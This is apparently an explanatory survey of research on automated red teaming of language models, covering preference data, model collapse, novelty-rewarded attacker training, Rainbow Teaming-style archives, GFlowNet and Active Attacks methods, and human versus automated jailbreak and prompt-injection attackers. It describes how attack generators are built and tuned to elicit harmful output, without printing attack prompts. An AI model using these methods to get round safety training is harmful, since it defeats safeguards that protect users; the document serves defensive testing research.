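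The model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when its harmful training examples were plain requests with no jailbreak, and 96.58% when they also included two kinds of jailbreak. Its rate of refusing harmless requests was only slightly higher with the narrower training, at 10.32% compared with 10.08%.

Other defences carry over less completely to other attacks. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trained models on a single attack, GCG, which adds a computed string of tokens to a request. On two models, this kept the success rate of a different attack at or below 50%, though the paper also says that training on one attack may not generalise well. Repeating the cycle can help. After three rounds of CHASE, the average harm score on the five test methods had fallen by 76%.

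All these tests involve requests for harmful content, so the right response to every attack is a refusal. A model that recognises the harmful request can refuse it whether it comes inside a thriller or a translation exercise. Many other failures don't share a single correct response. Training a coding assistant to keep passwords out of log files does little to stop it from deleting users' files, so a developer who never samples the second failure probably won't fix it by accident. The tests also use known attack methods, so they can't show how well a defence would work against methods nobody has invented yet.

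### Preference pairs from one model

A narrow sampler can weaken training even without an attacker. Developers often draw both answers in a preference pair from the model they are training.

Suppose a user asks how to store passwords, and both answers recommend a password manager in slightly different words. If the reward gap between them is 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 52.5% of raters prefer the better one, so if 1,000 such pairs were each labelled once, about 475 labels would favour the worse answer. With a gap of 2, about 119 would.

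A model also learns less from correctly labeled pairs when the two answers are nearly identical. DPO trains on the difference between the answers' log-probabilities, so the log-probabilities of any shared opening words cancel out exactly. The remaining difference may be in phrasing unrelated to safety or accuracy.

The more serious problem is a mistake that both answers make. If both cite the same invented court case, the label can only favor the better-written answer. To learn to avoid the mistake, the model needs a pair in which only one answer invents the case. If 20% of the model's answers avoid the mistake, 32% of random pairs contain one answer of each kind, but if only 1% avoid it, the share falls to about 2%.

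Developers usually check a reward model on pairs it hasn't seen, but these often come from the same source as its training pairs. Training the language model then pushes it towards high-scoring answers, which may look quite different from those pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalisation gap.

For example, if every labelled answer has between 100 and 200 words and raters slightly prefer the longer ones, the reward model may learn that longer is better. Nothing in the data shows that a 2,000-word answer is worse. The narrower the range of labelled answers, the sooner training reaches answers that nobody has checked.

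### Choosing pairs that differ

Developers can draw many answers and choose which ones to label or compare. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) labels only a small, varied subset of good answers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks seven answers spread from the lowest to the highest reward and compares the 21 kinds of pair they can form.

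Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose pairs so that training itself favours variety. Their method, DivPO, changes how DPO selects its two answers:

1. Draw a pool of answers to the prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put answers near the top of the reward range in one group and answers near the bottom in another.
3. From the top group, choose the rarest answer as the preferred one.
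4. From the bottom group, choose the most typical answer as the rejected one.

Standard DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO accepts slightly lower reward to train the model to prefer an unusual good answer over a common bad one. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because it uses uncommon words, or because another model rates it as unusual.

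In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The researchers drew 10,000 people from each version of the model. The table shows the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. "Fixed data" means pairs drawn once before training, and "fresh data" means new pairs drawn from the model as it trains.

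| Method | Fixed data | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| DivPO, rarity by word frequency | 45.0% | 54.1% |

The untrained model scored 24.1%, but this is inflated because fewer than half of its outputs were valid, and a smaller set tends to contain a larger share of distinct values. Nearly all of the trained models' outputs were valid, so it is fairer to compare them with each other.

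DPO kept less than half as much variety with fresh data as with fixed data. As the model's answers narrow, so do the pairs it trains on, which narrows the next answers further. DivPO avoided this because it kept choosing the rarest valid personas as the preferred answers.

The gains were smaller for longer texts. When the models suggested five keywords for a story, DivPO at one setting produced 74.6% more variety than DPO and lost 6.4% in quality. When Llama then wrote full paragraphs from those keywords, it used only 15% more different words. These are all creative tasks, and the paper doesn't test whether DivPO makes a target safer or helps an attacker find more failure modes. Like PoolDPP, DivPO can't select a kind of answer that never appears in the pool.

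### When a model's own samples are better

Drawing answers from several models to get more variety can make safety training worse. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with DPO on pairs from different sources, using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, and measured how often jailbreak prompts drew fully harmful answers.

Models were safest when trained on pairs of their own answers, with a reward model picking the best and worst. They were less safe when the pairs came from pools of answers from 6 or 11 models, and least safe when each pair set a stronger model's answer against the trained model's own. The source of the answers made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

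The likely reason is that when GPT-4o writes every preferred answer and the trained model writes every rejected one, the model can satisfy the training objective by imitating GPT-4o's style. With these pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, yet jailbreaks still worked. A simple classifier could also easily tell preferred answers from rejected ones. *DCRM* (2025) notes that some common methods always label the stronger model's answer as better, which makes this shortcut available throughout the dataset.

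This isn't evidence against variety itself. DivPO also uses only the model's own answers and gets its variety by choosing among them. The problem arises when the two answers in a pair differ more clearly in source than in content.

Whether a model's own samples make better preference data also depends on how much training the model has already had. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's own samples with a fixed set of answers from other models. One preference model labelled both kinds of pair, so the labels followed the same standard. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness.

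| Starting model | Fixed set | Own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT and a round on the fixed set | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Zephyr gained more from the fixed set at first, but after one round its own samples were far more useful. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied answers while it is still learning what people prefer, and good answers close to its own once it has learned this. Llama-3-Instruct's extensive earlier post-training is consistent with this conclusion. However, the results measure helpfulness, and a model can win more comparisons while still having the same rare failures.

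### Repeated training on generated data

When a model is trained on its predecessor's outputs, the loss of information can add up over generations. Shumailov and colleagues made this problem, called model collapse, widely known in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes it as a process in which each model learns from data that earlier models produced and gradually loses information about the real data. Rare outputs, in the tails of the distribution, tend to disappear first.

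Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are of some rare kind, and each new model learns from 1,000 of the previous model's answers and reproduces their proportions perfectly. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 answers include none of the rare kind, in which case no later model can produce it. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

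Average variety hardly changes in that time. Let *D* be the chance that two random answers are of different kinds, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. In a sample of *n* answers, the observed share of a kind with true share *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Adding these variances to the squared shares gives

$$E[D_{\text{next}}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)D$$

With *n* = 1,000, ten generations reduce *D* by only 1%. A developer tracking average variety would see almost nothing wrong while most of the rarest kinds vanished. If the process continues with no new data, the model eventually gives the same output every time, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse.

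Later work found that keeping the real data limits the damage. Consider a simpler task, in which each generation estimates an average from a dataset of *T* items with variance σ². The first dataset is real, and each later one comes from the latest estimate. If new data replace the old, every generation adds a fresh error, and the variance of the estimate after *m* generations is *m*σ²/*T*. If the data accumulate, the newest dataset is only one of *m*, so its error moves the estimate by only 1/*m* as much. The variance is then

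$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{m^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

After 100 generations, replacing the data multiplies the original variance by 100, while accumulating it multiplies the variance by about 1.63. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast for linear regression, where test error keeps growing if data is replaced but soon levels off if it accumulates.

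Accumulating data limits the loss but doesn't eliminate it. In the example, 100 real datasets would have cut the variance to a hundredth of its original value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* also notes that models trained on accumulated data do worse than models trained only on real data. Adding a small amount of new real data may not be enough to stop errors from growing. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors still built up when a tenth of each round's data was real, although the outputs spread out instead of narrowing.

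A tester who retrains an attack generator on its own successful attacks runs a similar loop. Keeping the original human-written prompts ensures that the training data always includes their kinds of attack, but it can't add kinds that were missing from the start. The loop also keeps only successful attacks, whereas the calculations above assume that every sample is equally likely to be kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves human-filtered data to future work, so its reassuring result may not hold for a generator that learns only from its successes.

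## Can search methods that reward novelty keep one model finding new failures?

An attacker model trained only to succeed tends to repeat the same attacks. Researchers have tried rewarding it for attacks unlike its earlier ones, keeping an archive with a place for each kind of attack, and training it to spread its samples over many prompts that work. These methods increase measured variety. But the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as different, so a search can score well and still miss failures that the measure doesn't capture.

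### Adding novelty to the reward

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added two kinds of term to the usual reward for a successful attack. If *x* is the attack, *y* the target's answer and *r(y)* a classifier's score for how toxic the answer is, the attacker π learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(y) - \lambda_E\log\pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

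The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which keeps the attacker's choices random. The two *B* terms compare the attack with everything the attacker has written so far in training. The first is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU score, and the second is the negative of its total cosine similarity to earlier attacks, measured with embeddings. Each repeat of an attack therefore earns less than the one before. Entropy alone doesn't discourage repeats, because an attacker that picks at random from the same ten attacks still has fairly high entropy.

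The attacker was a small GPT-2 model. When the target was another GPT-2 model continuing film reviews, the novelty terms made the attacks much more varied, and about as many succeeded as without them. Against models trained to follow instructions, the attacks were more varied and more of them succeeded. Hong and colleagues also tested an earlier method that rewards varied *answers* from the target, which produced less varied attacks. They explain that an attacker can earn that reward while repeating prompts it has already used many times.

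Summing an attack's similarity to all earlier attacks has a weakness. Suppose the attacker has written 90 fiction attacks and 10 role-play attacks, with a similarity of 0.9 between attacks of the same kind and 0.2 between different kinds. Another fiction attack has an average similarity of 0.83 to the earlier ones, another role-play attack 0.27, and an attack in a code it has never tried 0.20. The reward discourages more fiction but barely distinguishes an eleventh role-play attack from something new. DiveR-CT, another method from 2024, compares each attack only with its nearest neighbours, which would give a similarity of 0.9 for both the fiction and role-play attacks and 0.2 for the one in code. It also stops rewarding extra harmfulness once an answer passes a threshold, so the attacker has more to gain from trying something different.

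Later tests of novelty rewards are less encouraging. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained one attacker on success alone and another with an added reward for embedding distance. They then fine-tuned target models to refuse each attacker's prompts and tested them against attacks from six methods. The targets withstood 81.5% of attacks after training on the first attacker's prompts and 82.9% after training on the second's, a difference well within the variation between runs. The second attacker's prompts were far apart by embedding distance but fell into only a few categories of harm.

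### A general-purpose attacker

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, April 2026) tested a novelty term on an attacker meant to pursue any goal a tester describes. The goals came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and included getting a model to write malware or to output raw control codes that can disrupt a user's terminal. For each goal, a large Qwen model wrote 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise a request, which combine into up to 2,000 instructions. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, then trained on these instructions with GRPO, while another model judged whether its attacks succeeded.

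Training raised the success rate from 34% to 85% on goals seen in training, and from 21% to 29% on new goals. The best attacker trained against a different target reached 38% on the new goals. The trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied on average than the untrained model's, but attackers that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks. The detailed instructions probably helped, since the attackers usually followed the example and disguise they were given.

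The researchers then also rewarded attacks for differing from a set of reference attacks written by the untrained model. In one set-up, this slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on unfamiliar ones, and the successful attacks became more varied than even the untrained model's. When they added the same reward to the set-up that had worked best without it, training collapsed and hardly any attacks succeeded, even on familiar goals.

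Padmakumar and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the gain on unfamiliar goals could be chance. They also always gave the two rewards equal weight, so tuning the weights might prevent the collapse. The gain is still plausible, since without the novelty reward, success on some unfamiliar goals peaked early and then fell, apparently because the attacker was overfitting to the familiar ones.

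The design of the reward is a bigger problem for testers who want new failures, because the reference attacks stay the same throughout training. An attacker could move away from them, write nearly the same attack every time, and still collect the full bonus. Hong and colleagues' version avoids this by comparing each attack with the attacker's earlier ones. When the NVIDIA researchers read the attacks written with the novelty reward, they couldn't find anything new in them.

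### Breeding attacks in a grid

Quality-diversity search keeps many good solutions that differ from each other, rather than only the single best one. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applies it to red teaming with a grid of 10 risk categories and 10 attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for one combination. The search makes new attacks by altering old ones and doesn't require training any model.

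In this invented grid, letters stand for attacks, and each number is a classifier's estimate of how likely the target's answer is to be unsafe.

| | Role play | Slang | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A (0.9) | B (0.2) | empty |
| Privacy | C (0.6) | empty | D (0.7) |

One update might go as follows:

1. The software picks a parent at random from the archive, say D.
2. It picks a cell to improve, favouring cells with low scores, say fraud in slang.
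3. A language model rewrites D to be about fraud, then rewrites the result in slang. The new attack is E.
4. If E's wording is too close to D's, the software throws it away. Here it is different enough.
5. The target answers E. A judge model compares this answer with the target's answer to B several times, in both orders, and decides by majority that the answer to E is more unsafe.
6. E replaces B, and the software deletes B.

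If the software had picked the empty cell for privacy in slang, it would have stored the new attack there without a comparison, whether or not the attack worked. So a filled cell doesn't always contain a successful attack.

Step 3 relies on attacks being easy to adapt. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that a prompt that works for criminal planning may need only small changes to work for cybercrime. Samvelyan and colleagues checked this by searching for trivia questions that a model gets wrong. The search filled 97% of the grid when it adapted earlier questions and 90% when it generated every question from scratch.

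After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the attacks in the archive worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked against two less guarded ones. Rainbow Teaming also outperformed PAIR, which refines one attack at a time, on 100 specified harmful requests when both used the same model to write attacks. Rainbow Teaming's 1,000 prompts included 66 successes covering 41 of the requests, while PAIR's 2,000 prompts included 14 successes covering 11. A different judge accepted only 8 for Rainbow Teaming and 1 for PAIR, so the ranking is more reliable than the success counts.

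A retest after safety training gives some evidence that the search can keep finding successful attacks. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on attacks from 12 archives, then tested it on attacks from three others. The success rate of those attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the researchers ran a new search against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the attacks in the final archive worked. A tester who had only rerun stored attacks would have thought the model was almost completely safe. The researchers didn't sort the new successes by cause, so they may be new failure modes or better-hidden versions of old ones.

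### Larger archives and empty cells

A search that keeps only one attack per cell discards any weaker attack, even one that exposes a different weakness. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every attack that scores above a threshold. Against one target, it collected 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Of the best prompts from each cell, up to 95.6% worked against that target, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming.

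The two archives were about equally varied, but Dang and colleagues measured variety using only one prompt per cell, because comparing all 10,418 prompts would have taken too much computation. The variety of the full collection is therefore unclear. With about 100 prompts in each cell, the tester still has the original problem of working out how many show the same failure.

Empty cells are hard to interpret as well. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) searched a grid of six strategies, six ways of encoding text and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells and levelled off after about 20 of its 30 generations. The targets may have had other weaknesses that the search missed, because the prompts came from fixed templates wrapped around one generic request, which probably put many lengths out of reach.

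Not every filled cell contained a failure, either. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no attack scored above 0.4, the judge's score for ambiguous answers. Because all the attacks scored about the same, the scores also couldn't guide the search toward the ones worth improving. The test was fairly rough, since the judge only checked for refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of a sample.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

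Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. An attacker trained this way should keep writing a moderately good attack some of the time instead of dropping it for the best one. Yun and colleagues give the training loss for an attack *x* as

$$\big(\log\pi(x) + \log Z - \log R(x)\big)^2, \qquad R(x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

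where $\bar r(x)$ is the average probability that the target's answer is toxic, and *Z* is a number the model learns along the way. The loss is zero for every attack only when π(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. Suppose three attacks have *R* values of 6, 3 and 1, so that *Z* is 10 and their correct probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the attacker writes the third only 1% of the time, the bracket is log 0.1, or about −2.3. Training then raises that attack's probability, although it has the lowest reward.

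Training can also reuse old attacks from a store, so the attacker can still learn from a rare success it no longer writes.

However, RLHF with a KL penalty has the same optimum, *R*(*x*)/*Z*. A GFlowNet can therefore avoid the extra narrowing that occurs when training falls short of this optimum, but it can't avoid the narrowing in the optimum itself.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) found that an attacker trained with the GFlowNet objective alone either reached a high success rate but lost much of the variety in its attacks, or kept the variety but succeeded much less often. The paper adds a second stage, which trains the attacker to imitate the attacks collected in the first. In one comparison, the first stage took about 42 hours and the second about two.

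Even with the second stage, the attacker can get stuck on one request. Yun and colleagues give examples of its prompts that all ask how to find out where someone lives.

### Moving the target and restarting the attacker

Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues' method, makes old attacks stop working. It trains a GFlowNet attacker for a while, then fine-tunes the target to refuse every successful attack collected so far. Next, it resets the attacker to its original weights, empties its store of old attacks and starts again. After several rounds, it trains a final attacker to imitate the attacks from every round.

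The researchers fine-tuned one target on prompts from Active Attacks and another on prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker, then tried each method's attacks on the other's target. About 31% of the attacks from Active Attacks worked, compared with 0.07% of the ordinary attacker's. Across four target models, those fine-tuned on prompts from Active Attacks withstood 99.7% of attacks from all the methods tested, compared with 91.0% for those fine-tuned on ordinary GFlowNet prompts. Active Attacks also covered more categories of harm, and its repeated fine-tuning added only 6% to the training time.

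Active Attacks starts each round with a new attacker, while Tava's attacker kept its weights throughout. This may explain why updating the target only delayed the attacker's narrowing in Tava's results. In Active Attacks, each new attacker can narrow as much as the last, as long as it settles on different attacks, because the method combines the attacks from every round. Restarting the attacker may therefore matter as much as changing the target.

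The variety of the attacks stopped rising after about five rounds. Most of these tests used the same family of classifier for both the reward and the categories, so an error in how it classifies harm could affect both.

### Dividing the grid among several attackers

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* combines the grid with GFlowNet training and a population of four attackers. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. Each attacker starts with a random share of the styles, and every 400 steps the method reassigns them based on which styles each attacker writes most often. An attacker receives one cell at a time as an instruction. Its reward is the product of three probabilities: that the answer is unsafe, that it falls in the requested risk category, and that the attack has the requested style. Even a very effective fiction attack therefore gets a low reward if the instruction was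 to use slang.

The table shows the share of cells each method filled on three target models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| One attacker rewarded for success | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| One GFlowNet attacker | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| One attacker fine-tuned to follow cell instructions | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Four attackers, full method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

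The fourth row is the most useful for testers with little computing power. Its attacker was trained only by supervised fine-tuning on example attacks labelled with their cells, and it covered at least as much of the grid as the GFlowNet attacker. A good part of the gain therefore comes from asking for each kind of attack by name.

The full method did better than the GFlowNet attacker by filling more cells, while its individual attacks were about as strong. Dividing its total harm score on the Llama target by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the GFlowNet attacker.

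Rainbow Teaming's coverage is low partly because of how attacks were labelled. Its own software places each attack in the cell it was asked to write for, but in this comparison a separate judge chose the cell. Rainbow Teaming also started from a poorer set of prompts than the trained attackers. The full method kept its lead when a judge not used in training relabelled the styles, so it is unlikely that the attackers had merely learned one judge's quirks. However, the new judge used the same list of styles.

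### Varying scenarios in automated audits

Anthropic's open-source auditing tools, Petri and Bloom, both released in 2025, rely mainly on instructions for variety. A Petri user writes a short description of each scenario. An auditor model then acts it out with the target model over many turns, inventing users, documents and tool results, and a judge model scores the conversation. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, such as flattering the user, and has a model invent scenarios that might trigger it, so different runs can test the same behaviour in different situations.

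Long simulated conversations can expose failures that no single prompt would, including failures in how a model uses tools. But the range of scenarios depends on what the user describes and what the scenario-writing model generates. Running Petri a hundred times on one description mostly explores different ways for that scenario to unfold. To search more widely, a user needs more descriptions, or a model that is given the earlier scenarios when it writes new ones.

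### Failures outside the chosen categories

The main objection to all these methods is that they search only for the kinds of novelty their designers specified. A grid of risks and styles has no row for a failure that depends on conversation length, and an embedding may place two attacks far apart because they mention different subjects, even if they expose the same failure.

Samvelyan and colleagues' tests show how a grid can fill up without much variety. When they removed the check in step 4, the share of attacks that worked rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had found a few very effective prompts and was copying them into many cells with small changes. Such an archive could have all 100 cells full even if the attacks exposed only one failure mode.

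The DACE results are stronger evidence that failures outside the grid go undetected. Its attacker filled every cell, but the cells covered only single-message attacks, so filling the grid did not reveal that most requests would still succeed when spread over several turns.

A search can still trigger a failure that nobody listed. If one candidate in 1,000 triggers such a failure regardless of its cell, a search that tries 2,000 candidates has an 86% chance of triggering it at least once. But the archive may not keep it, because the judge compares answers only by how unsafe they are, and a strange but mild failure loses to an ordinary severe one. Testers could avoid this with fairly little extra work by saving every failing output, including those the archive rejects, and sorting them afterwards.

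The categories could also emerge during the search, which Samvelyan and colleagues suggest as future work. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks into "species" by text similarity instead of using a grid. This removes the fixed list, but researchers still have to choose a similarity measure, and Huang and colleagues found that embeddings of prompts alone tend to group failures by topic. To reward new failures, a search would have to compare what went wrong in the target's answers. The risk categories in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* partly do this because they depend on the answer, but they describe the kind of harm, not why the target's defences failed.

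## Do other models and people find failures that one model misses?

When one model's outputs keep repeating, a tester can draw some of the samples from another model. Suppose each draw from model A has a 0.001% chance of exposing some failure, and each draw from model B has a 1% chance. A thousand draws from A have about a 1% chance of finding the failure, while 500 draws from each model have about a 99% chance. The split also halves the number of draws from A, which lowers the chance of finding failures that B doesn't produce.

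| Chance per draw under A | Chance per draw under B | Found by 1,000 draws from A | Found by 500 draws from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 1% | 0 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% | 63% |

Splitting 1,000 draws evenly between models A and B raises the chance of finding any failure that B produces more often than A, and lowers it for any failure that A produces more often. Let *q* be the chance that 500 draws from A miss a failure. If B never produces that failure, the split lowers the chance of finding it from 1 − *q*² to 1 − *q*, a loss of *q*(1 − *q*). This loss can't exceed 25 percentage points for any one failure, and it is tiny for failures that A produces often. The gain on a failure that A almost never produces can be close to 100 points. But if B also rarely produces the failures that A rarely produces, adding B gains almost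 nothing.

### Choosing among 18 models

Liu and colleagues tested whether a pool of models gives more varied answers than one model. They used 18 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families and collected 50 answers to each open-ended request. The table gives the diversity coverage of those answers, the same score they used to compare list prompts.

| Source of the 50 answers | Real user requests | Hand-picked requests |
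|---|---|---|
| Best single model overall | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| Two best models overall, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| A random model for each request | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Best model for each request | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Choosing the best model for each request helped a lot, but the researchers could only do this after scoring the answers from all 18 models. The highest of 18 scores is also partly due to luck, so some of the gain would probably disappear if the same models answered again.

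A more practical method is to train a router, a small classifier that predicts from the request which model will do best. On held-out user requests, the router reached 26.3%, about a quarter of the way from the best single model to the best possible choice. With two models per request, it reached 26.7%. A fixed pair of models chosen on the training requests did no better on the held-out requests than a single model (23.8%).

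Mixing models from different companies didn't clearly help either. The pair that gained slightly on user requests was two OLMo models, while the pair that lost slightly on the hand-picked requests was a Qwen model and a Llama model. In a small test on ten requests, average coverage rose from 20.9% with one randomly chosen model to 24.3% with all 18, but the best single model reached 27.1%. A mixture therefore protects a tester who might otherwise pick a poor model, but it may do worse than a good model used alone.

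A second model could help more in a search for failures than diversity coverage suggests. Every good answer adds to that score, so it drops when a weaker model's answers replace half of a stronger model's. A red teamer may need only one of the weaker model's 25 prompts to be useful.

### Do different models give the same answers?

A second model can't add much if it writes what the first one would have written. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from 25 models. Answers to the same request from different models had an average embedding similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. The average similarity among one model's own answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The researchers warn that a group of models may not bring real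 variety if their training overlaps.

These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the similarity comes simply from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) builds a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

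Much, but not all, of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither study collected human answers, so it is unclear whether people's answers would have varied more.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, compared with 90.2% of answers from the original study. Thirteen other comparisons, such as a sculptor or a pickpocket, appeared at least seven times each, and 23 more appeared less often.

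The rare comparisons matter most to a tester, and average similarity reveals little about them. Two models that both choose a river 90% of the time will look very similar even if their other answers have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether each model has the same rare answers. They found that most of the rare comparisons came from five models that often offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons never appeared in an answer with a single metaphor. Much of this variety may therefore come from listing several options, which a tester can also get one model to do by asking.

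### Shared mistakes

A generator can also miss a failure by making the same mistake as the target. For example, if the generator writes a factual question and puts the wrong date in the answer key, a target that gives the same wrong date will pass. A judge model that makes the same mistake would also accept the answer.

Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the other (13% expected by chance). On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models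 also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Accurate models have fewer chances to disagree, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for that. Their measure starts from

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*_obs is how often the models agree and *c*_exp is how often unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. In the simplest version, agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions, so if they actually agree on 91%, *κ* is 0.5. The version that Goel and colleagues used also takes the models' probabilities into account and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

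Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. A preliminary analysis found a stronger trend among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes to the trend.

Models also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. By effective sample size, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. As with repeated sampling, this limit applies to averaging results, not to discovering new failures.

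Models' failures overlap less in at least one test of agents. *NRT-Bench* (2026) replayed the same 149 recorded attack sequences against four models, each operating a simulated control room. Exactly one model failed on 37 of the sequences, and the four together failed on about three times as many as any one of them did. Some of this may be chance, because a model can resist an attack in one run and fail in the next. But a tester who tried the attacks on only one of these models would have missed many of the others' failures, so testing another model is a poor substitute for testing the actual target.

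None of these studies directly measures whether two generators write the same tests. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues mostly studied models answering multiple-choice questions, and *NRT-Bench* held the attacks fixed. Their results give good reason not to assume that models from two companies are independent, but they can't show how much a second attack generator would add.

### People and automated attackers

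Most comparisons between people and automated attackers count successes, so they rarely show whether the two find the same weaknesses. In a recent OpenAI comparison, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a 2025 competition in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. They replaced each human-written attack with a new one written by a model and tested it on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as people when it couldn't try its attacks on the target first, and more often when it could. The specially trained GPT-Red had the highest success rate.

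GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted all of the competition's human attacks, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. So automated attacks may have covered the weaknesses these people exploited. However, the people wrote their attacks for earlier models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

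Other evidence favours people. A review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) summarises an earlier study on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Against one defence, people succeeded on 51.7% of requests, compared with 8.3% for several automated attacks combined. The figures were 75.4% and 10.0% against a second defence, and 87.9% and 68.3% against a third. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) lists HarmBench among the benchmarks where automated attackers beat people.

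Both results can be right, because they depend on which people and which automated methods take part. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human competitors range from experts to beginners, and that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts. Averaging over all human entrants can therefore understate how well people do, as comparing results per attempt can for automation.

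Whether people or automated approaches do better also depends on the task. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated approaches had higher success rates on most challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* adds that a benchmark fixes the harms and attack types in advance. Automation may search that set more efficiently, but the benchmark can't show whether the set includes the harms that occur after release.

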